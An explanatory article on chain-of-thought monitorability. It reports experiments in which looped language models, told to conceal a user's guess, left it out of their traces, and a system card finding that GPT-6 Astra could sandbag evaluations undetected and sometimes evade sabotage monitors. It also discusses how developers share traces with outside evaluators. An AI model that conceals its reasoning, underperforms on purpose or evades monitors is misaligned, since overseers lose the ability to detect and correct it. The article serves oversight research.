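Looped models such as Huginn-0125 repeat the same layers before writing each token, which lets them compute more without writing anything. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) used two small models from the Ouro family, which can run with different numbers of loops without retraining. They tried four loops, the default, as well as six and eight.

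Each prompt added useful information, such as the correct answer presented as the user's guess, and some prompts also told the model to hide the influence of that information. When the smaller model had to conceal the guess, increasing the number of loops from four to eight lowered its monitorability score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic puzzles, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions, and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering questions. The other five tasks showed no similar decline. Changes in accuracy or trace length did not explain the pattern.

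In one logic puzzle, the model's trace with four loops openly worked toward the user's guess. With six loops, the trace presented the guess as a check on the model's own reasoning, and with eight it did not mention the guess. This matters for self-verification because a monitor could easily read the six-loop trace as an independent solution that happened to agree with the user. That reading might be correct, since a single trace doesn't show whether the model would have reached the answer without the guess.

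Looping does not always make a model harder to monitor. Wang and colleagues also compared a looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Without instructions to conceal, the looped model had the highest average score, 81.35%, against 67.18% to 76.92% for the others. The models also differ in other ways, including their training data, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment that changed only the number of loops.

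### OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its trace, and better able to control what the trace contains. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

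OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and concluded that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the argument that long reasoning has to pass through the trace. Shorter traces do not seem to explain the whole decline in monitorability. According to the card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's at most output lengths, even for a monitor with access to the full context.

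OpenAI also reports that Astra behaved better than Sol, receiving about half as many flags for serious misbehavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If the flagging system relied partly on traces, some of the difference could come from Astra revealing less in them. But Astra also did better at respecting safety and security boundaries in OpenAI's other tests, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

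The cause of the lower monitorability is uncertain. Davies and Bearman (2026) write in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that press reports suggested Astra uses looped layers, but that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. A LessWrong post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that OpenAI considers the decline mostly or entirely unrelated to looping, also called recurrent depth, though the post's author doubts this. The experiments with Ouro do not settle the question, because they used much smaller models and found declines on only some tasks.

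Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher and the first author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, is "deeply worried" by the trend, according to Transformer. He called monitorability a core part of the company's strategy against misalignment and said it had no good substitute. For self-correction, greater control over the trace is a problem even if the model rarely uses it, because the model could presumably add a fake reversal or leave out a real one.

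### What developers disclose

Outsiders can check few of these findings without the raw traces, which developers have reasons to withhold. Davies and Bearman point out that competitors could use the traces to train their own models, and that traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They therefore recommend giving qualified third parties, such as governments and accredited researchers, access to the traces rather than publishing them in full. They also want these third parties to receive details of the model's design, because some models may do much of their reasoning outside the trace.

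Limited access has some precedent. Developers gave METR raw traces from internal models under agreed terms in a pilot risk assessment. Google DeepMind has said it may provide traces when a specific safety assessment justifies it. Anthropic has said it would generally try to share relevant information about model design with outside evaluators, but warned that the information could leak.

Davies and Bearman reviewed public disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind through mid-October 2026. They looked for five things: outside access to traces and design details, readability, faithfulness, the share of harmful behavior that monitors miss, and how much the trace improves monitoring over watching actions alone. No company had reported all five, though each item appeared in at least one company's disclosures. The companies also use different tests and definitions, which makes their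 results hard to compare. For instance, Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, but also said its traces were legible and informative.

For models that delete or overwrite text, an outside evaluator would need the deletion log as well as the raw trace.
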